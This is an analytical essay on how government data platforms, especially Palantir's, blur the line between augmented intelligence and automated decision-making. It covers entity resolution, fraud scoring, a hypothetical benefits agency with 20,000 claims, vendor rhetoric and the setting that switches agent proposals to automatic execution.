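# Augmented Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Government Data Platforms

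## What do these platforms do, and what counts as a decision?

A government data platform is software that joins the databases an agency already holds, so that its staff can search them together, see how the people and things in them are connected, and act on what they find. Police forces use these platforms to trace a suspect's associates, armies use them to plan missions and select targets, and tax authorities use them to look for fraud. The best-known supplier is Palantir, an American company. Computer Weekly lists several European competitors, including DataWalk in Poland and Itemis Analyze in Germany, and describes the underlying design as a "well-understood architectural pattern" whose parts Palantir has integrated more tightly than anyone else.

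A platform's output can lead to an arrest, a deportation, an air strike or a stopped benefit payment, so it matters who made the choice. Suppliers often describe their products as augmented intelligence, meaning software that helps a person reason and leaves the judgment to that person. An automated decision, by contrast, is a choice with consequences for someone that takes effect without a person having judged the case. The same platform can provide augmented intelligence in one part of its work and make automated decisions in another.

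### From database to action

The work starts with ingestion, which means bringing together and cleaning records that an agency usually keeps in separate systems and different formats. Palantir's *Platform overview*, the entry page to the company's technical documentation, describes connectors that read existing data stores in place, and a tool that lets staff use a large language model to classify, translate or summarise documents, or extract names from them. Even at this stage, software affects what an official will later read.

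The next step is entity resolution, in which software decides that records in different databases refer to the same person or thing. For example, a housing register might list "M. Okafor, 12 Mill Lane" and a payroll file "Mary Okafor, Flat 1, 12 Mill Ln". The software compares names, addresses and dates of birth and merges the two records if they are similar enough. Quantexa (2026), a British supplier, promises government buyers a "single view of entities" and claims to produce it faster and more accurately than any alternative on the market, though this is a sales claim. The software can make a false merge, which gives Mary Okafor the wages of a stranger with a similar name, or miss a merge, which leaves one person looking like two. Either error carries over into every later step, and an official who sees only the merged profile has little reason to suspect it.

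The platform then arranges the matched records in an ontology. In Palantir's products, the ontology is a model that turns database rows into objects (people, addresses, vehicles), links between them, and actions that staff can take on them. A row in a licensing table and a row in a patrol log become a man, the car he owns and the address where an officer stopped it. Palantir intends the ontology to represent "the decisions in an enterprise, not simply the data". The company divides every decision into data (the relevant facts), logic (the rules and models that apply to them) and actions (the changes that follow), and builds all three into the same model.

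In a description of its Gotham platform for British public buyers, Palantir (2024) outlines a typical investigation. An analyst searches all the data with one query, draws a suspected criminal network in a link-graph application, reads everything on file about one member, maps the whole group to see where its members have travelled, and writes a report on the result. Another application filters millions of records at a time. Nicole M. Bennett, a data governance researcher, writes in Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) that officials can search for people by details as specific as a tattoo or an immigration status, and that cross-checks that once took weeks now take hours or less.

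The functions described so far respond to an analyst's query. With an alert, the analyst sets criteria once, and the platform sends a notification whenever new data meet them. The feature is old, and a brochure for an early version of Palantir's software advertised map searches that an analyst could save for the "constant monitoring" of an area. A person still reads the cases, but only those that meet the criteria.

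Platforms can also score and rank cases. While a rule can mark every claim that shares a bank account with another, a statistical model can give each claim a probability of fraud and sort the list. According to Rumage's *Inside Palantir*, a company profile on the technology site Built In, police in New Orleans used Gotham to develop a database of people likely to commit or suffer gun violence, and police in Los Angeles used Palantir's software to identify chronic offenders and high-crime neighbourhoods, both of which then received extra policing. Outsiders can seldom check such rankings. As Bennett points out in Techdirt, Gotham is proprietary, and neither the public nor elected officials can see how its algorithms weigh data points.

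A recommendation, unlike a score, names an action to take. Rumage describes a Palantir video about a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan, in which Gotham detects unusual naval activity, helps analysts predict a warship's route, and then lists several possible responses with the benefits and risks of each. The officer watching the screen may choose freely among these responses, but somebody or something else wrote them.

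The last step is an Action, Palantir's term for an operation that can change a record inside the platform or trigger a change in an outside system, such as a payment system or a case file. Permissions determine which users or AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) may execute it, and under what conditions. Palantir writes that in most arrangements agents propose changes, which take effect only when a person accepts them. That leaves room for arrangements in which an agent with permission makes changes directly.

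The platform can record whatever the person chooses, along with the later results of that choice. Palantir recommends this so that the agency can use past decisions to retrain its models.

### Gotham, Foundry and AIP

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale and Stephen Cohen founded Palantir in 2003, and the CIA's investment arm put in $2 million early on. Rumage reports that about half of the company's revenue now comes from governments.

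Gotham is Palantir's product for defence, intelligence and police work. The United States Department of Defense, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security have used it. In its British sales document, Palantir shows much of the ordinary analytical software but leaves out the applications for "more sensitive workflows, such as targeting" and asks interested buyers to get in touch.

Foundry is the general data platform. Companies use it to run factories and supply chains. At least four civilian federal agencies in the United States also use it, including the Department of Health and Human Services. London's Metropolitan Police has bought a trial of Foundry for its professional standards work, which deals with the conduct of its own officers.

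AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform) dates from April 2023 and connects large language models to an agency's data and operations. An agency can use it to build agents that read the ontology and draft proposals.

The products are not strictly separate, since Gotham incorporates Foundry's capabilities and AIP works with Foundry. A government may also buy large-scale access without the public notice showing what staff will use it for. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), a British notice for a £240.6 million contract, refers to data analytics that support "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". The agreement runs from April 2026 to March 2029, according to a further notice by the ministry. A reader cannot tell from the product's name or from such a phrase whether a person or a program will make any particular choice.

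### Words for who decides

Decision support is output that a person receives before deciding, such as a search result, a score, a ranking or a recommendation. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a paper on measuring a person's share of responsibility for what a human and a machine do together, gives the usual boundary. The system may recommend an action, but a human makes the final selection. Augmented intelligence is both the design aim behind such software and the name companies sell it under.

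Much confusion comes from treating successive steps in a platform's work as one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These terms are useful, though the book presents them as its own working vocabulary, not an established standard. For example, "This claim is 80 per cent likely to be false" is a prediction, and "Suspend the payment" is a recommendation. A decision is made when a person or system settles that the payment will stop, and execution is the actual stopping of the payment.

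Engineers and soldiers use another set of terms to describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual action. All of these terms concern the moment of action. They don't cover how the case reached the person's desk, and a data platform's software does most of its work at that earlier stage.

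### Four stages, up to four answers

Research on pilots and other operators of complex machines offers a way to classify automation. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a high or low degree, independently of the others. *What to Automate* (2013) makes the same distinction between the type of automation, which is the stage the machine supports, and the level, which is how far control has passed from the person to the machine.

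The 2000 paper uses a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, which is closer to a human on the loop. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

One system can be at opposite ends of the scale for different stages. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) rates REsCUE, a program for executive coaches, at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and at level 1 for the remaining stages. The program picks out unusual cues in a client's behaviour, and the coach decides what they mean and whether to ask the client about them. Because REsCUE automates observation completely but leaves the coaching to the coach, labelling the whole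 system as either augmentation or automation would be misleading.

The same split appears in government purchasing. According to the notice for the Metropolitan Police trial, reproduced in UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026), the force wants to find out whether Foundry can "automate some analysis and reporting and support officer-led decisions". Automating analysis and supporting decisions are compatible aims.

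Researchers have reasons to treat the stages separately. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reviews earlier work and concludes that automating acquisition, analysis and implementation tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) reports that automated acquisition and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when they are right only about 70 per cent of the time. Automated decisions depend more on how well the person's trust matches the system's reliability, because the person can only comply or not comply. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), a paper about medicine, concludes that designers should choose the degree of automation separately for each activity.

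On this evidence, it is sensible for an agency to automate its analysis and leave the decisions to people. In a data platform, however, the analysis can determine much of a decision before a person is involved.

### A benefits agency with 20,000 claims

A hypothetical agency pays housing benefit to 20,000 people, one claim each. It has enough caseworkers to examine 400 claims a month. It buys a platform that shows the caseworkers the 400 most suspicious claims.

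| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | New claims, payroll records and the address register flow in every night | Software |
| Analysing it | Matching of records to claimants; a fraud score for each of the 20,000 claims | Software |
| Selecting a decision | For each of the 400 claims: pay, ask for documents or suspend | Caseworker, who sees the score |
| Carrying it out | The payment stops and a letter goes out | Software, after the caseworker clicks |

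The agency's director can say that a human decides on every suspension, and a critic can say that the agency has automated almost everything, and both are right because they are referring to different rows of the table.

But the table leaves out an earlier decision. Before the caseworkers chose between paying and suspending, the software had decided which claims deserved attention at all. It gathered the data, did the analysis, cut the list off at number 400 and delivered the files. No caseworker judged any of the 20,000 claims at that point, and nobody has looked at the 19,600 below the cutoff. Managers set the rule by choosing the number 400, and perhaps the model as well, but they did not apply it to any individual claim. The four-stage scheme can handle this if one applies it to each decision in turn instead of to the system as a whole. The earlier decision then counts as automated from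 end to end.

Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 claims are false, that 120 of these are on the list, and that the caseworkers never make a mistake. They stop the 120 false claims and clear the 280 honest claimants who were also on the list. The agency goes on paying the other 80 false claims, which are among the 19,600 that the caseworkers never open. Human review in this agency can therefore clear an honest claimant whom the model wrongly flagged, but it can't catch a false claim that the model missed. If the model is designed only to detect fraud, review also does nothing for claimants whom the agency pays too little.

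Nor does the review come in time for everyone it does reach. If the agency holds back payment while a file waits in the queue, 280 people who are entitled to their money go without it for a while, on the strength of a score that no one has yet examined. That is a consequence, and it took effect before a person judged the case. (Whether the law would treat it as an automated decision is a separate matter, with its own tests.)

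The caseworkers could never have examined all 20,000 claims. If they had drawn 400 at random, they could have expected to find about four false ones, compared with 120 from the platform's list. Every agency with more cases than its staff can examine has to select some, whether by tip-off, by habit or by taking whatever is on top of the pile, and a good model may well select better and more evenly than any of these methods. Automating the selection can be the right thing to do, but "a human decides" does not describe a process in which software selects the claims that people examine.

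Real agencies have set up the same arrangement. Rumage cites an analysis by Wired magazine which found that the Department of Health and Human Services had used Palantir's tools to screen and audit grants, and to flag those whose wording touched on diversity programmes or "gender ideology". Even if an official read every flagged grant with an open mind, the choice of terms had already determined which grants came under scrutiny.

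The effect can also build up over time. If the invented agency follows Palantir's suggestion and retrains its model on recorded decisions, it will have new results for 400 claims a month and none for the rest. The 80 false claims that the model missed will not appear in those results as mistakes, so the agency cannot use them to improve the next version unless it also checks a random sample of the other 19,600 files.

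## What do vendors claim when they say that software augments the analyst?

The idea that computers should help people think but leave judgment to people predates Palantir by more than forty years. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for a decision.

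Licklider, a psychologist, had looked into the need for such a partnership by observing himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds learning what he needed to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it would take.

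He acknowledged that a sample of one is thin evidence, but his complaint describes the daily work of an analyst whose records sit in six incompatible systems. It is an argument for the part of a data platform that gathers, converts and matches those records. It applies much less to scores and recommendations, which come at the point where, in his account, the thinking begins.

Licklider did give the computer some of that thinking. It would evaluate suggested courses of action wherever the statistics allowed, and it would do some pattern-matching and "relevance-recognizing", though with a "clearly secondary status". People would handle very improbable situations, which he considered too common in total to neglect. He distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, in which engineers set out to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine can't.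 The people in such systems, he wrote, are there "more to help than to be helped". The caseworkers in the imaginary benefits agency, who open the 400 files that software sends them each month, are in a somewhat similar position.

Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most tasks eventually. A study group on the Air Force's future research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. The AI researcher Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads him as describing a period of augmentation that may be a temporary stage before full automation.

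The engineer Douglas Engelbart brought the word "augment" to prominence in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute for the Air Force. In a shorter published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and find solutions. He counted language, methods and training as means of augmentation, along with machines, and insisted on studying all of them together with the person as one system, in which a change to one part spreads to the rest. His example was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. Its owner would type faster, but would also start to compose differently, and might attempt more complicated trains of thought.

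Engelbart's term "language" refers to the concepts a person uses to sort the world. An ontology supplies such concepts to everyone who uses the platform. On his view, then, an agency that installs an ontology changes how its analysts think, even if the software never recommends anything.

### The PayPal story

Palantir's founders came to the idea of augmenting analysts while working on payment fraud at PayPal, according to Shyam Sankar, then a director at Palantir, in MIT Technology Review's *Software That Augments Human Thinking* (2014). They had designed an automated system to flag fraudulent transactions. Sankar said it caught 80 per cent of the fraud, "the dumb fraud", but missed the work of the most sophisticated criminals. PayPal then built analysis tools that let people search for the remaining 20 per cent by following their own suspicions through the data.

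Udekwu (2017), in *Programming Insight*, a doctoral dissertation on Palantir's software, reports a slightly different version from the company's own material, in which PayPal survived because it turned away from the automated methods its competitors used. Peter Thiel and his colleagues thought the approach would work in many other fields, and in 2004 Thiel paid for a prototype by a PayPal engineer and two Stanford graduate students.

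In Sankar's version, PayPal automated most of the detection and gave people only what was left, so the story supports automation as much as augmentation. The 80 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it is a share of all fraud, and nobody can count the fraud that neither the machine nor the people found.

To explain why the last fifth should need people, Ari Gesher, a Palantir engineer, told the magazine that an algorithm that works everything out from past data does very well until the adversary changes. A fraudster who learns which payments trigger a flag, for example, will stop making them. The magazine added an example from chess. In a 2005 online tournament, two American amateurs with three PCs beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers because they had found a better way of working with their machines. The result is striking, but it applies to the chess programs of 2005 and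 to a game that, unlike intelligence analysis, has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

### Kift's essay of 2019

Paula Kift, a privacy and civil liberties engineer at Palantir, set out the company's case in "Augmentation as artifice: a Palantir look at AI", an essay published on 30 October 2019 on about:intel, a discussion site on intelligence agencies. The site's editors had asked several writers whether AI would solve the agencies' "information overload", and collected their answers under the title *Artificial Intelligence*.

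Kift argued that AI is overrated. Some organisations, she wrote, want systems that work like human minds ("strong AI", which she considered science fiction), and others will settle for systems that imitate human reasoning within one narrow task ("weak AI"). Both groups hope that machines that think like people, or imitate human thinking, will think better than people. She proposed instead building machines that complement human thinking by doing what people do poorly.

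Kift illustrated the difference between the two kinds of thinking with the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to send back. His answers convince them that he speaks the language, though he understands none of it. In Searle's view, a computer running a program is in the same position. Kift concluded that computers don't assign meaning or grasp how one thing causes another. They can, however, make data easier for people to understand and flag correlations that a person may want to examine as possible causes.

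In practice, this means an ontology of linked persons, objects and events. Its purpose, she wrote, is to enable experts "to ask the right questions", and the software is not meant to provide the answers.

Her practical reason for keeping human analysts is that models leave things out. Intelligence targets are often well funded and determined to avoid detection, and sooner or later something will matter that nobody included in the model. The model also has no way to represent the possibility that such a thing might exist. For example, a model of smuggling routes might cover only lorries and boats. If the smugglers switch to drones, the model has no field for them and shows little smuggling that month. An analyst who reads a farmer's complaint about a humming noise at night may begin to wonder whether the smugglers are using drones.

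Kift wrote that analysts may still misread the data or decide badly, and that augmented intelligence "does not solve the problem of human error". She acknowledged bias, limited understanding and poor engineering among designers as well as operators. In her view, the software can still give people fuller and clearer information and make their conduct easier to check. Her example was a Palantir feature that turns technical audit logs into a searchable display, so that compliance staff who can't program can see whether an analyst has opened or exported files improperly.

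### The argument in four premises

Kift's essay, together with other statements by Palantir's staff and founders, contains an argument that one can set out in four premises:

1. Human judgment contributes something that machines lack.
2. The software informs, and the person decides.
3. Responsibility therefore lies with the person and the agency.
4. Audit logs let others check what that person did.

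If all four premises hold, an agency can use the software in the most serious matters without handing judgment or accountability to a machine. The question here is whether each premise supports the conclusion the vendor draws from it. The studies discussed later address how officials behave in practice.

Searle's argument supports the case for human judgment less than Kift supposed. In the Chinese Room, the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's even though he understands no Chinese. So even if Searle is right that a machine won't understand what it finds, it doesn't follow that it will overlook a terrorist or misjudge a claim. An agency that cares about finding the right people needs an argument about performance, such as Kift's point about unmodelled variables. Unlike a philosophical argument about understanding, that point can also be disproved by evidence.

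Moreover, a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone, even when the person notices things the machine misses. Suppose that software judges 100 cases as fraudulent or honest and gets 90 right. An analyst reviews them all and overrules 12. In five of the 12, the software was wrong, and the analyst has caught errors that no machine would have caught. In the other seven, the software was right, so the total correct falls to 90 plus 5 minus 7, or 88. To support the vendor's claim, the analyst has to be right in more than half of the overrides, and Kift's argument gives no reason to expect that.

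The claim that software merely informs is partly right. An analyst who searches the records, opens the documents and writes up a conclusion has made the decision, just as a historian does after using a library catalogue to find sources. But a catalogue does not rank suspects, and when Kift's software flags a correlation "worth examining", it has made a selection. Such a selection can decide a great deal, as in the benefits example, where 19,600 files were left unopened. Licklider gave computers a secondary role in recognising what is relevant, whereas Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, writes in a white paper that with AI, relevance has become the main problem with data, and offers the company's software as the solution.

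Even an analyst who receives no flags works with categories that someone else has chosen. *Missing link*, an article on the German technology site heise online, points out that processes built on Palantir's ontology can change how an organisation works. Udekwu argues that algorithms, graphs and experienced analysts together produce the "insight" such a system yields, and that all of them shape what the organisation ends up knowing. The lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier and the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff go further in *A New Operating System of the State* (2026). They argue that a government that relies on private platforms for its knowledge can gradually lose transparency, the separation of powers and the limits on what it may use data for. That could happen even if every analyst decided every case freely.

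Being responsible for a decision requires more than approving it. We usually hold people answerable for a choice when they could have known what was at stake and could have chosen otherwise. A caseworker who approves a decision with two minutes per file and no access to the reasons behind a score hardly meets either condition. Where a person does answer for a decision, others may have to answer for it too, and one party's fault does not cancel another's. If police raid the wrong flat because a platform merged the records of two men with the same name, the analyst may be at fault for not checking, the agency for leaving no time to check, and the vendor for a careless matching rule.

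In its reply to a Pentagon request for information on responsible AI, Palantir (2023) repeated Kift's remark about the failings of "designers and operators" and recommended that military ethics training treat AI as a tool in soldiers' hands, comparable with their other tools, including weapons. The comparison is fair, but the maker of a rifle that misfires isn't excused because a soldier pulled the trigger. Licklider had foreseen this difficulty, expecting that in many operations the contributions of people and equipment would blend so completely that no one could easily separate them.

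The case for audit logs is the most concrete of the four, and it is convincing for detecting misuse. If a police officer looks up a former girlfriend, the log will record the search, and an interface that a compliance officer can read makes it more likely that someone will notice. Palantir has since extended the idea. Its documentation page *AI ethics and governance* describes "Checkpoints" at which users must acknowledge or justify a decision that AI has suggested. The platform also records which version of the data was used for a decision, which could help a court or an inspector reconstruct what an official had on the screen.

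A log entry can prove that an official approved a proposal at 10.42, but not that the official thought about it. Typed justifications may show more, or may turn into a phrase that everyone pastes in. Logs of what analysts opened also leave out the cases that never reached them. In Kift's description, the "others" who can check are compliance and oversight teams with access to the system. They don't include the person whose name is in the file. A log makes accountability possible for an institution that has the staff, independence and will to read it, and the vendor can't supply any of these.

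### From "human-driven analysis" to "human-agent decision-making"

In Palantir's early descriptions of its software, the analyst does the thinking. Udekwu quotes the company's promise of "conceptual analysis at the speed of thought" in a 2007 blog post, a 2013 post about preserving "the essential role of human judgment and individual responsibility", and a line from its 2014 website about "human-driven analysis of real world data". In the same year, Gesher told MIT Technology Review that the company's method was the opposite of automated decision-making. Seventeen years after the company's founding, Lonsdale still described its original thesis as the belief that technology "should augment, not replace human beings".

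By October 2024 the vocabulary had changed. Krishnaswamy's white paper, which is undated but was online by then, opens with the claim that Palantir's software powers "real-time, AI-driven decision-making". Palantir's post *Connecting Agents to Decisions* (28 April 2026) instead uses the phrase "human-agent decision-making".

The documentation page *Why create an Ontology?* uses the newer phrase and retells an example from the white paper almost word for word. A fictional manufacturer loses its supplier of the material for surgical masks. A program called Disruption Bot works out how to reallocate stocks, and a human analyst reviews the plan. The manufacturer's name has changed from Titan to Onyx, the "copilots" have become "agents", and Palantir now counts security as a fourth component of every decision, beside data, logic and action. The AI's permissions have hardly changed. In both versions,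 it prepares actions for a person to review by default, but the manufacturer may allow trusted processes to complete an action without human review.

The new phrase mentions the human again, but as one of two parties to the decision, so it does not mark a retreat from automation. In 2019 Kift had left the decision to the human alone.

Palantir has not dropped the older language either. On its ethics page it still holds that AI systems should "enhance rather than replace human decision-making", and it promises that critical decisions will stay under human control. In Palantir's *The Ontology system*, another page of the same documentation, it writes that feedback from users can "power the journey from augmentation to automation". (A profile on a recruitment site, hackajob's *Palantir Technologies*, has the slogan "AI-powered automation for every decision", though recruitment copy is poor evidence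 of how a product works.)

These statements are consistent if people keep the critical decisions and software gradually takes over the others. But the vendor leaves the customer to define which decisions are critical. An agency with 20,000 claims may consider stopping one housing payment routine, even though it is critical to the tenant.

### Does human judgment still add what machines lack?

Much of the case for augmentation rested on what computers could not do. In the Stanford eCorner talk *The Relationship of Man and Machine* (2013), Palantir co-founder Stephen Cohen said that computers could not work out the right framing for a problem and were very bad at finding patterns unless someone had already described the problem in enormous detail. He spoke of respecting "what only man can do", then added "or just at least for now".

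The hedge was wise, because the premise no longer holds as a general statement about what machines can't do. A language model in 2026 can suggest several ways to frame a problem when asked, and it can read a pile of reports without a long description of what to look for. In the surgical-mask example, Disruption Bot finds a plan based on a newer model "that the supply chain analysts had not yet considered". This reverses Kift's argument, in which the human sees a possibility that the machine overlooks. The example is invented and shows only what Palantir now wants its customers to expect.

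Parts of the claim hold in narrower forms. One is that a caseworker can get information that no database contains. For example, a caseworker can telephone a claimant and learn that the unexplained deposit in her account was a collection for her husband's funeral. This advantage comes from the caseworker's position and owes little to any special human faculty. It would shrink if an agency gave a software agent a telephone line or took away the caseworker's time to make calls.

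Another claim concerns error. Palantir told the Pentagon that no model will ever be fully accurate, and that a human in the loop provides a critical check. Analysts aren't fully accurate either, so the value of the check depends on whether they and the model make different mistakes. An analyst who goes back to the original documents may well catch what the model got wrong, but one who reads a summary written by the same model will probably repeat its mistakes. Independent checking becomes harder to preserve as agencies use language models for more of the reading, yet the vendor's argument for human review oddly leaves this out.

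The moral form of the claim depends least on the state of technology. In the same reply, Palantir recommended human involvement to ensure "moral agency and culpability", especially where a system affects people's livelihoods and well-being. One can believe that a person should be accountable for a deportation or an air strike even if a machine would choose better on average. It is at least plausible that whoever is accountable for a death should understand what death is, so Searle's argument is more useful here than it was on performance.

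This is a respectable position and probably the best one available to a vendor in 2026. But if the machine really is more accurate, insisting on a human decision means accepting some additional mistakes that will affect people. The analyst also has to do more than under the older argument, which only required catching errors. Taking moral responsibility for a decision requires the analyst to judge the case, not just approve whatever the software recommends.

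### Other vendors, same defence

IBM, like Palantir, claimed Licklider as an influence. Zachary Lemnios, then IBM's director of research strategy, told MIT Technology Review that Licklider's ideas had helped shape the company's work on "cognitive computing", which included virtual assistants and chips designed to operate like brains. In the same article, Sankar contrasted Palantir's approach with the "AI bias" of the technology industry. Five years later, Kift named IBM's Watson as an example of weak AI, the approach she wanted intelligence agencies to abandon. The two companies had traced quite different designs to the same paper, which suggests that buyers learn little about a product from its claimed link to Licklider.

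Firms with much narrower products can use the same defence. The maker of a risk score can call it an aid to the judge or caseworker who reads it. The maker of face recognition software can call a match an investigative lead, which the police must confirm before they arrest anyone. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the products provide very different amounts of help.

With a link graph, an analyst can open the record behind each line and check whether two people really shared an address. A bare score of 80 comes with no records to check, so its reader can only accept it, ignore it or investigate the whole case again from the beginning. With a face match, an officer can compare the two photographs, but seeing a resemblance confirms almost nothing. The software picked that photograph out of perhaps millions because the face resembles the suspect's, so the officer will see a resemblance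 whether or not it is the same man. Independent evidence would have to come from somewhere else, such as a receipt or a witness who knew him. A maker that calls the match a "lead" is telling the police what to do next, but cannot ensure that they do it.

### What the framing does for the vendor, and what can be said for it

Vendors have commercial reasons to say that software augments the analyst. Officials are more likely to buy a system that leaves their authority intact than one that replaces them. The claim also allows a company to take credit without taking the blame. Lonsdale writes that Palantir's software allowed counter-terrorism experts and special forces to "neutralize thousands of adversaries" and to prevent dozens of attacks. A company that credits its software with a share in those results must accept that the software influenced the decisions that led to them, and that it has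 a share in the mistaken decisions as well. The claim may also have a legal advantage, since some places have special rules for decisions that a machine makes alone.

The claim may still be sincere. Palantir's engineers were writing about human-computer symbiosis in 2007, long before there was any AI regulation to avoid, and they built link graphs and searchable records, as one would expect of people who believed in it. Some people outside the industry hold the same view. Three weeks before Kift's essay, about:intel published one on how AI could augment human creativity by Jo Cavan and Paul Killworth of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which had no product to sell. In the title of a piece she contributed in 2020, the legal scholar Marion Oswald advised agencies to learn from the machine but not to let it take decisions.

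A company that takes augmentation seriously will also build different software. Palantir's reply to the Pentagon proposes that the system label information that comes from AI and show its origin. Users would have to acknowledge the limits of AI analysis before getting access to it, and a person would have to act before a model's output became a lasting product for use in targeting or intelligence. The company's first recommendation was not to use AI at all for some problems, and its example was research that tries to predict sexual orientation from faces. It also wrote that anyone who decides to remove human oversight should do so "with the utmost gravity".

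Unlike a slogan about human judgment, these proposals could be checked by an outsider. Whether a particular agency has followed them depends on how it has set up its copy of the software.

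## What separates a proposal from an automatic action in the software?

In Palantir's software, one setting can determine whether a program suggests a change or makes it. The setting is in Automate, an application where an agency sets what the platform does whenever a condition is met. *Automate*, Palantir's introduction to the product, lists example conditions that include a time ("every Monday at 9 AM") and the arrival of a new high-priority alert. Palantir calls the response an effect, which can be a notification, a change to a record, or a run of a function that the agency has built in AIP Logic.

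AIP Logic is a tool for building functions around a large language model without writing code. Someone at the agency writes instructions in ordinary English, chooses which objects the model may look up, and specifies what the function should produce. Palantir's *AIP Logic* gives the example of a function that reads an email about a supply problem, looks for similar past problems, and recommends a solution. A function can also produce edits to the ontology, such as changing the status of a benefit claim from "in payment" to "suspended".

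### From a new record to an accepted proposal

Suppose the invented benefits agency wants to compare new payroll data with the incomes its claimants have declared. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* describes the steps. An employee creates an automation that monitors a set of objects, in this case all claims with a new payroll record. When a claim enters the set, the automation runs the function on it. According to Palantir's *Logic effects*, this kind of function runs once for each claim, by default in groups of 20. The function finds an undeclared wage and drafts an edit that would suspend the payment.

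If the agency has chosen automatic execution, the platform applies the edit and the claimant's payments stop, but if it has chosen staging, the platform saves the edit as a proposal and leaves the claim unchanged. A reviewer can select the proposal in the Proposals tab to see why the function created it and what it would change. The "Agent decision log" tab shows the steps the language model followed. When the reviewer accepts the proposal, the platform executes the action and moves the proposal to the "Applied" column.

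The decision log gives the reviewer more information than a score alone. It may show, for example, that the model relied on a payroll record for somebody at a different address. It is less useful for noticing what the model never looked up, and a language model's written account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

Palantir offers the same choice for chatbots. According to Palantir's *Tools*, the tool that lets a chatbot change the ontology can run automatically or wait for the user to confirm. Under the manual setting, according to a reply to AryanThadani02's question on the company's forum, *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, the chatbot fills in the required fields and the user can correct them before running the action, rather than only accept or refuse the suggestion.

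### Who can see a proposal, and for how long

An open proposal disappears from view after 24 hours, and until then only the person who set up the automation can see it. Palantir cites "security considerations" as the reason. The limit is awkward for an office where several people share a queue. A proposal that the function drafts on Friday evening will be out of sight by Monday morning. Palantir does not explain what happens to it then, but the data don't change until somebody accepts it. A claimant therefore keeps receiving a payment that the function proposed to suspend, or goes without one it proposed to restore.

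Palantir states this limit in its questions and answers on automations that use AIP Logic. That guidance covers an older and a newer way of connecting an AIP Logic function to Automate, with the same review workflow for both, so the limit probably applies to either. But Palantir's *Action effects*, which covers automations that run actions of any kind, does not mention the limit, so it would be wrong to treat it as a rule for every automation on the platform.

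An agency can also do without the Proposals tab by having the function automatically create a "suggested suspension" object, which every caseworker can open in an ordinary application for as long as the agency likes. The edit would be automatic, but it would only add a suggestion, and a caseworker would still decide whether to stop the payment.

A reviewer might accept a proposal to mark a claim "high risk" without knowing that the mark triggers another automation, which suspends the claim. Automate supports such chains, and Palantir's *Branching automations* describes a condition that is met when another automation has finished. The choice between a proposal and an automatic action governs a change to data, which may come well before or after the decision that matters to the claimant. Anyone who wants to know whether a person made that decision has to follow the chain as far as the payment.

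### The customer's choice

When the edit does stop the payment, the only difference between augmenting and automating is the setting. The instructions, the model, the data and the drafted edit are the same in both cases. Palantir describes Logic functions as able to "analyze data, make decisions, and propose or automatically execute Ontology edits". An agency could therefore test a function for six months with staff reviewing every proposal, then switch to automatic execution without changing the function.

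Palantir advises customers to choose automatic execution "only when the action's purpose, potential impact, and recovery path justify it". It recommends staging for "consequential or ambiguous" actions, and warns that without review an incorrect proposal could change operational data at scale. This is good advice, but an agency could easily take recovery to mean only restoring the record, when it also has to consider whether the person affected can recover. An official can restore a claim's status in seconds, but that does not help a tenant who has meanwhile lost her flat.

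The guidance on Automate is also only advice, and nothing in it obliges an agency to set up a human review point. Palantir's ethics page refers to "mandatory human review points", and such a point may well be mandatory for the caseworker once the agency has set it up.

An agency that wants a firmer guarantee has two options. Palantir describes a switch that the agency can turn off so that no automation in Automate can submit a given type of action. The agency can also protect an automation, so that nobody can change it until the required colleagues have compared the old and new versions and approved the change. Without that protection, someone can move an automation from proposals to automatic execution with an ordinary edit, which could affect more claimants than a caseworker does in a year. Palantir's *Permissions* does require anyone who edits an automation's conditions or effects to become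 its owner, which at least links the change to a named person.

Palantir holds its customers responsible for these choices. Its *Data protection and governance* assigns the proper handling of data, including the use of audit logs, to the organisation's own "data owners". In its privacy statement, Palantir (2025) calls itself solely a "data processor" for what customers do with personal data on its products. In data protection law, a data processor is a company that handles data on someone else's behalf.

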